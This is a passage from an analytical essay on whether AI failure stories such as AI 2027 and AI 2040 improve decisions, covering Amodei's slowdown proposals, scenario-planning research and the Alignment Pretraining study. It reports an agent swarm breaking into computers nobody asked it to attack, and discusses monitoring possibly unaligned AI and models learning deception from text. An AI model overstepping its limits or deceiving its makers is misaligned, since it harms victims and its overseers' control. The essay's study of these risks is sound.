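In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz called Dario Amodei's essay good in many ways, especially for readers new to the subject, but thought its demands were too weak for the danger it described. He also objected to some of its language. He thought "doomerism" served as a slur against anyone much more worried than Amodei, and he found phrases such as "autonomy risks" too mild for the possibility that everyone dies, because they give people who don't want to listen an easy way out.

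Mowshowitz's most detailed complaint is that Amodei attacked a straw man, an argument for disaster that assumes an AI obsessed with a single narrow goal. He quotes Yudkowsky's answer that the number of goals doesn't matter. An AI that wants paperclips and staples has as much use for power as one that wants only paperclips, and the single goal just makes the explanation easier. A commenter on a forum copy of the review thought Amodei had a point, since an AI that ruthlessly pursues a complicated goal still behaves as if obsessed, but objected that Amodei called such single-mindedness a hidden assumption when others had carefully argued for it as a conclusion. That seems the fairest criticism, because Amodei offers evidence that current models don't behave this way but doesn't answer the argument that more capable ones would.

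Another of Mowshowitz's objections matters more for anyone making a plan. Amodei's adviser studies a country of geniuses that stays roughly as clever as when it appeared. Mowshowitz says the geniuses would immediately start building better AI, so asking how to live with them for several years is mostly the wrong question. Amodei wrote in the same essay that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successors without help, but he left this out of the thought experiment, and he could write a list of categories without including it. Someone who wrote the story forward, as AI 2027 does, would have had to say what the geniuses did next.

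### From limited rules to a slower pace

By June, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown how dangerous AI could be in cyberattacks, Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough. He proposed rules like those for aircraft, under which outside experts would test the most powerful models for four kinds of danger and the government could block any model that failed.

In September Amodei went further and wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. And in the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with similar aims and greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers,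 causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

This is closer to a failure story than most of what he wrote in January, when he said that nobody needed a specific, narrow one. It has an actor, a route, a date and a price, and by September 2027 people can judge whether agents have become that capable. The change fits his January condition that stronger measures would require stronger evidence and enough detail about the danger to write rules against it. He used a general argument to ask companies to publish their tests, but described something that could happen within a year when he asked them to slow down.

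His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they can check whether it keeps its promises. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law would otherwise prevent such agreements. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

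Amodei changed his position less than the titles suggest. In January he already wanted democracies to use part of their lead to be more cautious, and in September he still opposed a halt. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He now considered a deliberate slowdown by the leading companies possible, even though there was still no way to make authoritarian states comply, which was the obstacle he had named in January.

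He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling dangerous AI. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine" and thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. This adds a condition to the leverage argument, which is that extra time helps only if people know how to use it. A critic could answer that a treaty or an inspection system takes years to prepare, and that governments could have started in 2023.

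The proposal soon met the obstacles he had described. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported it, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

On 30 November Amodei published proposals for a law that would require a company that trains a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block models whose abilities had outgrown their safety measures, but Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he proposed no specific thresholds. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period.

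The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei wanted to slow to 50, but after reading the new offer he revised this to 85. He thinks the driver has to stop. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a critical level of ability. Waiting periods of 14 days each would then add up to 84 days. Under the proposed law they would add up to 360 to 540 days, roughly the lower half of the "year or two" that Amodei had hoped for. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because staff and older models could keep working on the next system during the waiting periods.

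Others want a ban. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support one that included every relevant country. If Amodei mainly fears that China would continue, a treaty that China could not secretly break would address that fear. If he would still oppose a pause, his real reasons are the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, and he should defend those.

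### A plan written as a story

The AI Futures Project tried to describe such a treaty in AI 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls the plan an arms control deal at heart, "an old and simple idea" for which the team tried to work out the details. As Scott Alexander summarises it in *Introducing Plan A*, the plan has four stages:

1. In the late 2020s, the American president proposes joint regulation of AI and China agrees. The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can inspect.
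2. In the early 2030s, companies train stronger models in these data centres. The two governments set a ceiling on the models' abilities and raise it together.
3. In the mid-2030s, they stop at about the level of the best human minds. They keep these systems under heavy guard and put them to work on alignment, medicine and much else.
4. Around 2040, when they are very sure that the systems are aligned, governments give AI the final say over such things as nuclear weapons, while humans continue to decide policy. Superintelligence follows soon after.

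The inspectors' task would be manageable because only a few companies design advanced chips, only a few factories make them, and most of the chips are in data centres too large to hide. The team estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. Each side must still assume that its rival has hidden the remaining 1.5% and is using them to build a military AI. The team calculates that such a project would take more than ten years to produce a decisive advantage.

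The plan doesn't delay for fifty years, partly because of that calculation and partly because treaties break down. Alexander mentions the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years. And as chips and algorithms improve, people will be able to train dangerous AI on equipment small enough to hide. The plan prepares for a breakdown. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, each government could have a switch that disables its rival's new computers. The United States might also build data centres in Mongolia, and China in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war.

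A story can add these details to a statement of principle. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would also track chips and limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model. It would halt dangerous advances until people can proceed safely, however long that takes. AI 2040 has to explain what people do with the time, which exposes the conflict between moving slowly enough to solve alignment and finishing before the treaty collapses.

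The third stage is the most worrying. The plan assumes that the systems may not be fully aligned and relies on guards, searches and AI monitors from other companies and countries. Amodei warned in January that AI systems across the industry share training methods, so they could fail in the same way. A monitor from another country is a safeguard only if its makers trained it differently.

AI 2040 also contains an optimistic vision. Every citizen receives a dividend of $25,000 in 2033, which grows to $1.6 million a year by 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Alexander calls this part of the plan a "pleasant fantasy". Readers can reject it and still judge the chip inspections on their merits.

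AI 2040 gives only a 5 to 20% chance that something like its plan happens, and Kokotajlo thinks there would be a roughly 15% chance of catastrophe even then. By these figures, the chance that the world follows the plan and avoids catastrophe is only about 4 to 17%. A low chance of adoption doesn't make the plan a bad recommendation, since it only has to be better than the alternatives. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe without any plan at 10% shouldn't conclude from Kokotajlo's 15% that the plan would increase the risk, because they would presumably also think the plan safer than he does.

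### Who supplies the political will?

The plan depends on an American government with unusual foresight. Alexander acknowledges that the authors made the United States wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries still act in their own interests, including by trying to thwart it when that benefits them. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the scenario assumes political leaders will by 2028 think about AI as safety researchers do. The reader said that most politicians treat AI and China as separate issues and find the idea of superintelligence absurd.

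The story partly addresses this for the 2030s, when AI systems with good records as forecasters advise voters and politicians, who become more willing to accept large reforms. But the treaty comes before those advisers, and it depends on several frightening incidents that convince the government it is losing control. Trump's response to Amodei in September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, suggests that one such incident isn't enough. Washington did agree that month to set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline requires far less trust than letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

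Alexander defends AI 2040 as a minimum standard for rival proposals. When a politician proposes to ban data centres, retrain workers or weaken safety rules to compete with China, Alexander wants people to ask where the proposal would eventually lead, and whether that outcome would be as good as the one in AI 2040. He also cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, when whoever has a plausible plan ready determines what follows. On this view, AI 2040 doesn't have to show that governments want its plan today.

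The floor is a good test of whether a politician has thought beyond the next election, but it can be unfair to modest proposals. AI 2040 assumes a wise president, while a bill has to get through the actual Congress. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30% if nothing changes. A plan like AI 2040 that would cut this to 15%, but has a 10% chance of adoption, lowers the overall chance of catastrophe by 1.5 percentage points. A modest law that would cut it only to 25%, but has a 60% chance of passing, lowers it by 3 points. All of these figures except the 15% are invented, but a less impressive proposal can do more good if it is more likely to pass.

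Governments might also adopt only part of the plan. If the United States moved its companies' chips into data centres open to Chinese inspectors before China had agreed to do the same, it would give away information and get nothing in return. Research on inspection methods is much less risky, because it would be useful even if the treaty came late or took a different form.

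## Whether failure stories lead to better decisions

Writing AI 2040 led the AI Futures Project to change its policy priorities, so a story can change a decision, at least when the people deciding also wrote it. Showing that the decision improved takes more evidence, and people who claim this can differ widely in what they mean by "improved".

### Four meanings of "better"

An official who has read a failure story might decide better in any of these senses:

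- She considers more causes. Before, she thought only of hackers, and now she also thinks of a manager who retrains a system until the odd results stop.
- Her probabilities are better calibrated, which means that about 20% of the events she calls 20% likely actually happen.
- She changes her choice, for example by funding inspections that she would have refused to fund.
- Things turn out better than they would have otherwise.

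People count a changed choice as a success even when the new choice is worse. Wack judged Shell's scenarios by whether they changed people's view of the world, and that standard has the same weakness.

An improvement in one sense doesn't guarantee an improvement in the next. Suppose an inspection programme costs $2 million and would prevent a failure that would cause a $100 million loss. The programme is worth its cost if the chance of the failure is above 2%. An official who correctly raises her estimate from 5% to 10% after reading a story has a more accurate estimate, but she would have paid for the programme anyway. A colleague who raises his from 1% to 3% changes his decision, but if the true chance is 0.5%, he spends $2 million to prevent an expected loss of $500,000. Even the first official will usually see no benefit from the programme, because nine times out of ten there is no failure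 to prevent.

People often offer evidence for one meaning as evidence for another, as they did with the 30% figure for premortems.

### Confidence ranges

The little evidence that bears on failure stories comes mostly from scenario planning in business and government. *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis* (Frith and Tapinos, 2020) argues that most of the literature explains how to do scenario planning and asserts that it works, but rarely supports this with robust evidence. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, searched for experiments on managers' judgement and found three, all with students.

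In the earliest experiment, described in *Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993), Schoemaker's MBA students chose strategic issues that mattered to them and forecast quantities such as profit margin or market share, with ranges showing how sure they were. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges. People usually make such ranges too narrow, so this was probably an improvement. But Phadnis and colleagues point out that the experiment had no control group, and students who spent the same time thinking about their forecasts in some other way might also have become less sure.

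Schoemaker thought that scenarios work by using one bias to counteract another. A manager might be sure that next year's profit margin will be between 8% and 10%. A vivid account of a price war makes a margin of 4% seem more likely than it should, so she extends her range to include it. Her range may now be about right, even though she overestimates the chance of a price war. On this theory, a detailed story is useful because people believe it more than they should. This excess belief can also overcorrect, as it did with Tetlock's experts.

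A second experiment, by Kuhn and Sniezek in 1996, had the opposite result. Psychology students forecast things like Chicago's murder rate and the world's population decades ahead. Those who read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group was. Scenarios may make people less confident about a business they know well but more confident about a subject they have hardly considered. If so, the effect of an AI failure story could depend on how much its reader already knows about AI.

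Later researchers have not confirmed Schoemaker's explanation. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) report that they failed to replicate his findings in a similar experiment. They also count work by Phadnis and colleagues against him, but that evidence is weaker because the experts were asked how sure they were of a yes-or-no recommendation, not how wide a range they would put around a number.

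The wording of the task may matter more than the scenario. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025), Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues gave people one step of a standard scenario exercise, which asked for extreme high and low values for an outcome such as British deaths from coronavirus. People asked for "plausible" extremes chose much the same values as people asked for "probable" ones. Only those asked for "surprising" extremes went further. Scenario planners usually ask for plausible futures because they hope this will free people from thinking about probability, and the AI Futures Project asks for a plausible story too. Someone who wants a team to consider strange ways AI could go wrong should perhaps ask for surprising ones. The experiment shows only that people will imagine more extreme outcomes if asked, not that those outcomes are realistic.

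### Transport experts who changed their minds

The best evidence about real decision-makers comes from three workshops that Phadnis and colleagues ran at American transport agencies. The agencies invited experts, including heads of transport firms and government planners, to advise on roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The experts first gave their recommendations in an online survey. At the workshop, each expert worked through one imagined future with a small group and answered again. The groups then compared all the futures, and the experts answered a third time.

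At an ocean port workshop, 69% of the experts' judgements changed between the first survey and the last, but their average confidence barely changed, from 81.1% to 81.4%. Researchers who measured only confidence would have concluded that the workshop had no effect.

When the experts changed their judgements, they tended to favour investments that suited the future they had just studied. When an investment was useful in that future, 63% of the changed judgements became more favourable to it, compared with 47% of changed judgements overall. When it was wasteful there, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% overall. Just before the second survey, the experts had voted on which investments were useful, so part of this pattern may only show that people agree with what they have just said. Still, the pattern suggests a danger in reading a single failure story. An official who has just spent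 a morning studying AI 2027 will probably prefer policies that work in that scenario, whether or not it is likely.

Experts who were certain at the start changed their minds about half as often as the others. If the same is true of beliefs about AI, a single failure story will have the least effect on people who are already sure that AI is harmless or that it will kill everyone.

The third workshop tested whether comparing several futures makes people prefer flexible plans. At a federal agency, 27 experts chose how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure, such as border crossings and ports. The least flexible option was to build specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside for that type of infrastructure. The share of answers that favoured specific projects fell from 65% to 50%, while the share that favoured a fairly flexible option rose from 12% to 23%.

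This is evidence of changed choices, from people who knew that the agency would use their advice. But there was no control group here either, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. The 351 pairs of answers also came from only 27 people, so the result is less certain than it would be with 351 independent pairs. Flexibility also has a drawback, because setting money aside delays a bridge that the country may need. The experts' first answers may have been right.

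### Worse forecasts and good reviews

The third student experiment came closer to measuring the quality of decisions. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) studied 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. The reduction in framing bias is encouraging for failure stories, since a policymaker shouldn't prefer a plan because its author talks about lives saved instead of lives lost. The improvement in decision quality is less encouraging because, according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated their own decisions.

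An experiment in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) shows how misleading such ratings can be. The researchers gave 68 business students the past 20 weeks of sales for each of six phones and tablets, then asked them to forecast the next week's sales and divide a limited production capacity among the products. The sales figures were randomly generated around an average of 125 units a week, so the best forecast was always 125. One group saw only the sales figures. The other two also read a best case and a worst case for each product, written in mild language for one group and strong language for the other.

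| Group | Average forecast error (units) | Expected total sales (units) | "Scenarios were useful for constructing forecasts" (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales figures only | 16.9 | 665 | |
| With mild scenarios | 24.3 | 628 | 4.4 |
| With strong scenarios | 23.4 | 643 | 4.3 |

The students who read scenarios made worse forecasts and worse production decisions, but thought the scenarios had helped. Of the 408 estimates of how much sales would vary, all but six were too low, and scenarios made no significant difference to this overconfidence.

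The harm seems to have come from how students combined the scenarios with recent sales. After high sales, they apparently believed the best case and ignored the worst, and after low sales they did the reverse. Leaving out some small terms that could be due to chance, the researchers estimated that when a fairly steady product had sold 20 units above average in the last week, students without scenarios forecast about 21 units too many and students with scenarios about 30. Readers of AI stories may do something similar. Someone who reads a failure story and an optimistic vision in the week of a serious AI incident may find the failure story obviously right, but may find it hysterical after a medical breakthrough.

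A second paper makes it even less clear that people should read both kinds together. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting when assessing the implications* (2019), Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues asked people to forecast product demand or a stock index, assuming that a best or worst case came true. People who had also seen the opposite scenario made more extreme forecasts, even though describing a best case doesn't change what would happen in the worst case. Similarly, reading "Machines of Loving Grace" might make people expect AI 2027's future to be even worse than they otherwise would.

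The sales experiment was a less favorable test of scenarios than real life would be, though, because the sales figures were random. A supplier dispute or a good magazine review in the text had no effect on what the product would sell, so students could only do worse by taking the scenarios seriously, and they had no way to know this. A failure story, by contrast, can contain true and useful information, such as how a company's testing works. The experiment is strong evidence that people can't tell from their own impressions whether a scenario has helped them, but much weaker evidence that good scenarios do harm.

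### Companies that plan with scenarios

The fourth meaning, a better result, matters most and has the least evidence. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) found that companies that used scenario planning grew faster, earned a higher return on capital and were more profitable. Phadnis and colleagues note that the causation could be reversed, because strong companies may be more likely to use scenario planning.

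Invented numbers show how large this effect could be. Suppose there are 50 strong companies and 50 weak ones, and scenario planning is useless. Half of the strong companies do it because they have staff to spare, but only a fifth of the weak ones do. Then 25 of the 35 companies that plan are strong (71%), compared with 25 of the 65 that don't (38%). A consultant could present these figures accurately and still mislead clients into thinking that planning helps.

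Case histories describe how a scenario led to a decision. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* credits one scenario with persuading the delivery company UPS to invest in retail locations. The scenario, "Brave New World", described a deregulated global market very different from the one UPS faced in 2001. But apart from such anecdotes, the article says, evidence that scenarios affect executives' judgement is "almost nonexistent". People also tell stories about scenarios that helped companies more often than stories about scenarios that went unused.

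In government, a good scenario may also not reach anyone who can act on it. The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 pieces of research on scenario planning and found several reasons why well-made scenarios can have no effect on policy. They may contain information that policymakers don't need, lack the support of influential people, have no secure place in the organisation meant to use them, or fail to account for how institutions work. AI 2040 could be criticised for the last of these, because its plan needs a much wiser government than the present one.

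### The game Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise about a race to build advanced AI. Four teams play two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, each team decides how to divide its AI research and chooses up to two other actions, such as a treaty or a cyberattack, without knowing what the other teams have chosen. A facilitator then decides what happens. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

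In the reported games, companies usually race, and they often neglect safety internally while stressing it to governments. Teams steal one another's models or secrets in nearly every game. Several teams often reach the most advanced AI at the same time, and a side that expects to lose may use military force to stop the winner from using its AI. The games that end well almost always include cooperation between rivals.

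These are the reflections of the three people who ran the games. They also designed the game and co-wrote the paper. During play they decide what follows from an unusual action and how safe an advanced system turns out to be. A facilitator who believes that only cooperation prevents disaster will tend to rule that way, and his games will then confirm his belief. The three also compared notes over the years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently. They filled in the record form for only 17 of the 43 games and relied on client reports or memory for the rest.

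Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They also report that running the game made them more worried that an AI race would lead to war, and more willing to accept that China might win the race if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. This is believable evidence that many hours of play can change what people think, but it doesn't show that the new views are more accurate.

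The paper contains even less information about the players. At least 39 of the games included people who already worked on AI or were training to, and five took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI is common. The team had also evaluated players but had not yet published the results. If the evaluation asked them whether the game was useful, it has the same weakness as the ratings in the sales experiment. A better test would be to let several groups sign up, randomly choose half to play first, and then give all the groups the same forecasting questions before the other half play.

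Games may still be a good way to think of possibilities, such as the lie detector in the AI Futures Project's exercise. Thinking of possibilities is the first meaning of "better", and an organisation short of ideas could reasonably pay for a game for that reason.

### AI stories and their readers

Some critics fear that stories about extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, about its present harms, or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more.

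This is good evidence against the simplest version of the fear. But the critics could still be right about parliamentary committees even if they are wrong about the public, because people can easily worry about two things at once, while a committee with time for one hearing has to choose. Headlines are also far shorter than failure stories, and greater worry does not count as a better decision in any of the four senses.

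Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, say that millions of people read AI 2027, including Vice President Vance, but they don't connect it to any decision. Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI that seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. OpenBrain's managers face the same problem in the story, but plenty of American politicians worried about China without reading AI 2027, so Vance's answer doesn't show how much the story influenced him, if at all.

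Tracing a decision to the story requires knowing what an official intended before he read it and what else he learned before deciding. By late 2026, officials had also learned of the attack on Hugging Face, several pauses at AI companies and a public argument among those companies' leaders. Amodei, for example, cited real events as his reasons for stricter proposals. At Shell, too, the last doubters gave in only after the oil embargo. A story may prepare people to understand an event, but this is hard to prove because almost everyone can claim afterwards to have been prepared.

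CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* may have had a more immediate effect. Bloomberg suggested that the memo helped cause a dip in share prices, which would mean it changed what people did and not only what they told a survey. But share prices move for many reasons in any week, so even this effect is uncertain.

Whether investors made a better decision depends on what the shares were worth. If a fair price was 100, a fall from 103 to 101 brought the price closer to it, but an equal fall from 98 to 96 moved it further away. The size of the fall therefore doesn't show whether they decided well. Later events won't easily settle the question either, because the memo gave no probability. Low unemployment in June 2028 would not show that investors had been foolish to take the danger seriously. If the memo was meant to get people to consider a neglected possibility, share prices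 are a poor measure of its success. It would be more useful to know whether anyone responsible for unemployment benefits read it and checked how the system would cope with 10% unemployment.

### A trial that would tell us more

A randomised trial could separate the four meanings. The organisers would recruit people who work on AI policy, such as legislative staff, civil servants and employees of AI companies, and put them into teams of four. They would assign whole teams at random, because officials usually decide in groups and one persuasive member can change everyone's answer. Random assignment matters because people who volunteer to read about AI disasters probably worry about them already.

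Each team would receive one of three packets that take equally long to read:

- a failure story
- a briefing with the same facts, causes and probabilities, arranged by topic and without characters or plot
- an introduction to AI and the laws that apply to it, with no account of how it could fail.

Comparing the second packet with the third measures the effect of the information, and comparing the first with the second measures what the story adds, which none of the studies above can measure. If a trial compared the story only with no reading, researchers might credit the story with an effect that came from facts a two-page memo could have supplied.

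One story would not be enough, since the result might depend on its quality. The organisers could use six stories by writers who disagree about AI and put an implausible step into half of them, such as a government signing a treaty that it has every reason to break. If the faulty stories change readers' views just as much as the others, readers are responding more to the writing than to the argument.

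The measurements would follow the four meanings:

1. Before any discussion, each person privately lists ways that a given AI project could fail. Judges who don't know which packet she read score the list for plausibility and remove duplicates.
2. Each person gives probabilities for about 40 events that will or won't happen within a year, such as a company reporting that an agent escaped its test environment. The score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so a forecast of 30% costs 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't.
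3. Each team divides a fixed budget among measures such as safety tests, inspection methods and screening of DNA orders, once before reading and once after. The organisers spend some real money the way the teams decide, to discourage careless answers.
4. Each team revises a disguised plan from a real project in another industry that later failed. Experts who know what went wrong judge how many of the actual problems the revised plan would have prevented.

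The fourth test is based in part on the torpedo experiment on premortems. It uses a historical case that isn't about AI, because the outcome is known. A tabletop exercise about AI would be closer to the subject, but the facilitators' beliefs would partly determine who did well.

The trial would need about 64 teams for each packet, or 192 teams and 768 people in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two packets, which is a fairly large effect. Detecting an effect half that size would take four times as many teams. Busy officials won't volunteer in such numbers, so a realistic trial might start with graduate students in public policy and repeat the most promising comparison with officials. The organisers should also test everyone again after six months, because nobody knows how long the effect of a scenario lasts.

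If the story and the briefing lead to equally good lists and forecasts, but the story changes budgets more, the story mainly persuades. That could still be useful if the briefing's facts justify the change and officials would otherwise ignore them. If story readers also do better at the forecasts and the historical case, that would be the first direct evidence that failure stories are planning tools. But nobody could score their estimates of human extinction after a year, and a reader might get better at predicting leaks and failed safety tests while getting worse at judging what those lead to.

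## Whether failure stories can help cause the failures they describe

Such a trial would measure how a failure story changes its readers' decisions, but those decisions can also change whether the story comes true. A failure story could make a disaster more likely if it persuaded countries to race to build advanced AI or convinced people that nothing could be done. Developers also train AI models on text that includes predictions about AI, and the models could learn from failure stories to behave like the AIs in them.

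### Rivalry

Saffron Huang, who studies the societal impacts of AI at Anthropic, criticised AI 2027 soon after it appeared. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, an interview about the scenario, her main complaint is that AI 2027 makes the future look inevitable. She says it advertises its authors' forecasting credentials but doesn't show readers where somebody could change the outcome. She also finds very little coordination in the story, in which a committee's vote of 6–4 or 4–6 decides the fate of humanity.

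Her interviewer argues that once a government assumes a rival country wants to escalate, it interprets whatever that country does as escalation and responds in ways that drive the escalation it feared. She thinks the early Cold War went roughly like this.

Huang reports that Kokotajlo replied that his team didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and didn't expect to have that much influence. They planned to publish a positive vision and policy recommendations later, because these would make more sense to people who understood where the world was heading by default. He also preferred a broad public conversation to asking a few powerful people to use their influence privately. Huang thought Kokotajlo underrated his own influence and asked why the team hadn't waited and published everything together.

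She was right about the influence, since millions of people went on to read AI 2027. Readers had the forecast for fifteen months before the team published its full plan, AI 2040, which is built around a treaty with China.

Whether a story about a race encourages one depends on which part of it a government believes. Suppose a government values the outcome at 10 if both countries hold back, 6 if it races alone, 4 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. Let *q* be the probability that the rival holds back. Then

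- holding back is worth 10*q*
- racing is worth 6*q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 + 2*q*.

Holding back is better if *q* is above 0.5. A story that lowered the government's estimate of *q* from 0.6 to 0.4 would lead it to race. If its rival read the same story and reasoned the same way, both would race, although both would have preferred not to.

But in AI 2027 the race ends with everyone dead. If this ending persuades the government that a race between both countries is worth only 1, racing is worth 1 + 5*q*. Holding back is then better whenever *q* is above 0.2, so a government that puts *q* at 0.4 would now hold back. So the story may make readers keener to race if they remember only that China stole the model, and less keen if they remember the ending.

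Talk of an AI race was common in America before AI 2027. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought the day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, more than two months before AI 2027 appeared. Its message to the new president was "America Must Win the AI War". Wang's company stood to gain from government spending on AI, so he had a reason to promote the idea of a race whether or not anyone wrote failure stories.

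An older warning, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, may have contributed more. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, connects Silicon Valley's views to the term "decisive strategic advantage", which it traces to the book and which means technology sufficient for complete world domination. Bostrom wrote the book largely to warn about superintelligence, but a reader who believes that the winner of a race to build it could dominate the world has a strong reason to want to win. The article expresses doubt that AI will give anyone such an advantage. It doesn't show that people would have raced less without the term, and companies seeking government support could have found other arguments.

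A spiral also requires both sides to hear that they are in a race, and at least one Chinese news report on AI 2027 left everything about China out of its timeline. Optimistic visions can encourage rivalry too, as Amodei's entente strategy might. Failure stories could plausibly encourage rivalry, but there is little evidence that any particular one has led a government to race.

### Fatalism and backlash

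In "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "false and self-fulfilling". He also blames the alarmists of 2023 and 2024 for a backlash, and thinks they helped make AI a polarized and gridlocked political issue.

The first claim would be true if failure stories led people who could have prevented a disaster to stop trying. Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety, and together they lower the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, each contributing equally. If a story discourages 100 of them into quitting, the chance rises to 11%. But if the same story also inspires 200 equally capable people to join, the chance falls to 9%. One would have to count both groups to know the story's effect.

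A friend of Huang's in AI safety found AI 2027 depressing and felt discouraged, but this is one person, and Huang doesn't say that the friend stopped working. Yudkowsky and Soares expect almost any superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone, but they still campaign for a ban, so people can think a disaster very likely without thinking it inevitable.

The survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi don't settle the question, because the worry they measured can lead to either effort or resignation. A better survey would ask people separately how likely a disaster is and whether anyone can prevent it, then give them a chance to act, for example by writing to their representative. If failure stories make people fatalistic, those who read them would rate disaster as more likely, be less likely to think anyone can prevent it, and write fewer letters.

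Amodei bases the claim about backlash on the order of events, and he describes the rise of the least sensible voices as his impression. Alarm peaked in 2023 and 2024, and by 2025 politicians were talking mostly about opportunity. But the change of president also fits those dates, as does Mowshowitz's explanation, a coordinated campaign by people with money and power at stake. Hoes and Gilardi found no immediate backlash on average, since alarming headlines increased concern. Some readers could still have become less concerned, though, and polarization may take years to spread through parties and the press.

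Pessimism about politics can also be self-fulfilling. In January 2026, Amodei considered a substantial slowdown untenable. If the heads of all the leading companies had continued to share that view, nobody would have proposed a slowdown or learned whether the others might accept one. When Amodei did propose one in September, the heads of three rivals supported it. The problem with authoritarian countries remained, but cooperation among rival companies was less hopeless than it had seemed while they were silent.

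### How text could affect an AI's behaviour

Amodei also suggests that AI models might rebel because they have read so many stories in which AIs rebel. The proposed mechanism has four steps:

1. A developer trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Some of the text describes AIs, in novels, news reports, safety research and failure stories.
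2. To predict this text well, the model has to learn how the AIs in it usually behave. If they often deceive their makers, the model learns to expect deception from an AI.
3. In later stages, called post-training, the developer trains the model to act as a helpful assistant. The assistant is also an AI.
4. When the model meets a situation that post-training did not cover, it falls back on its earlier expectation and does what an AI in the text would do.

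Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. It doesn't require the model to want anything beforehand, only to continue a familiar kind of story.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models that differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than the leading models have, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

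The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they used a word list to remove documents about AI and unfriendly depictions of other intelligent non-humans, about 9% of the pretraining text. They trained the remaining two on ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs chose harmful actions in one model's documents and good actions in the other's.

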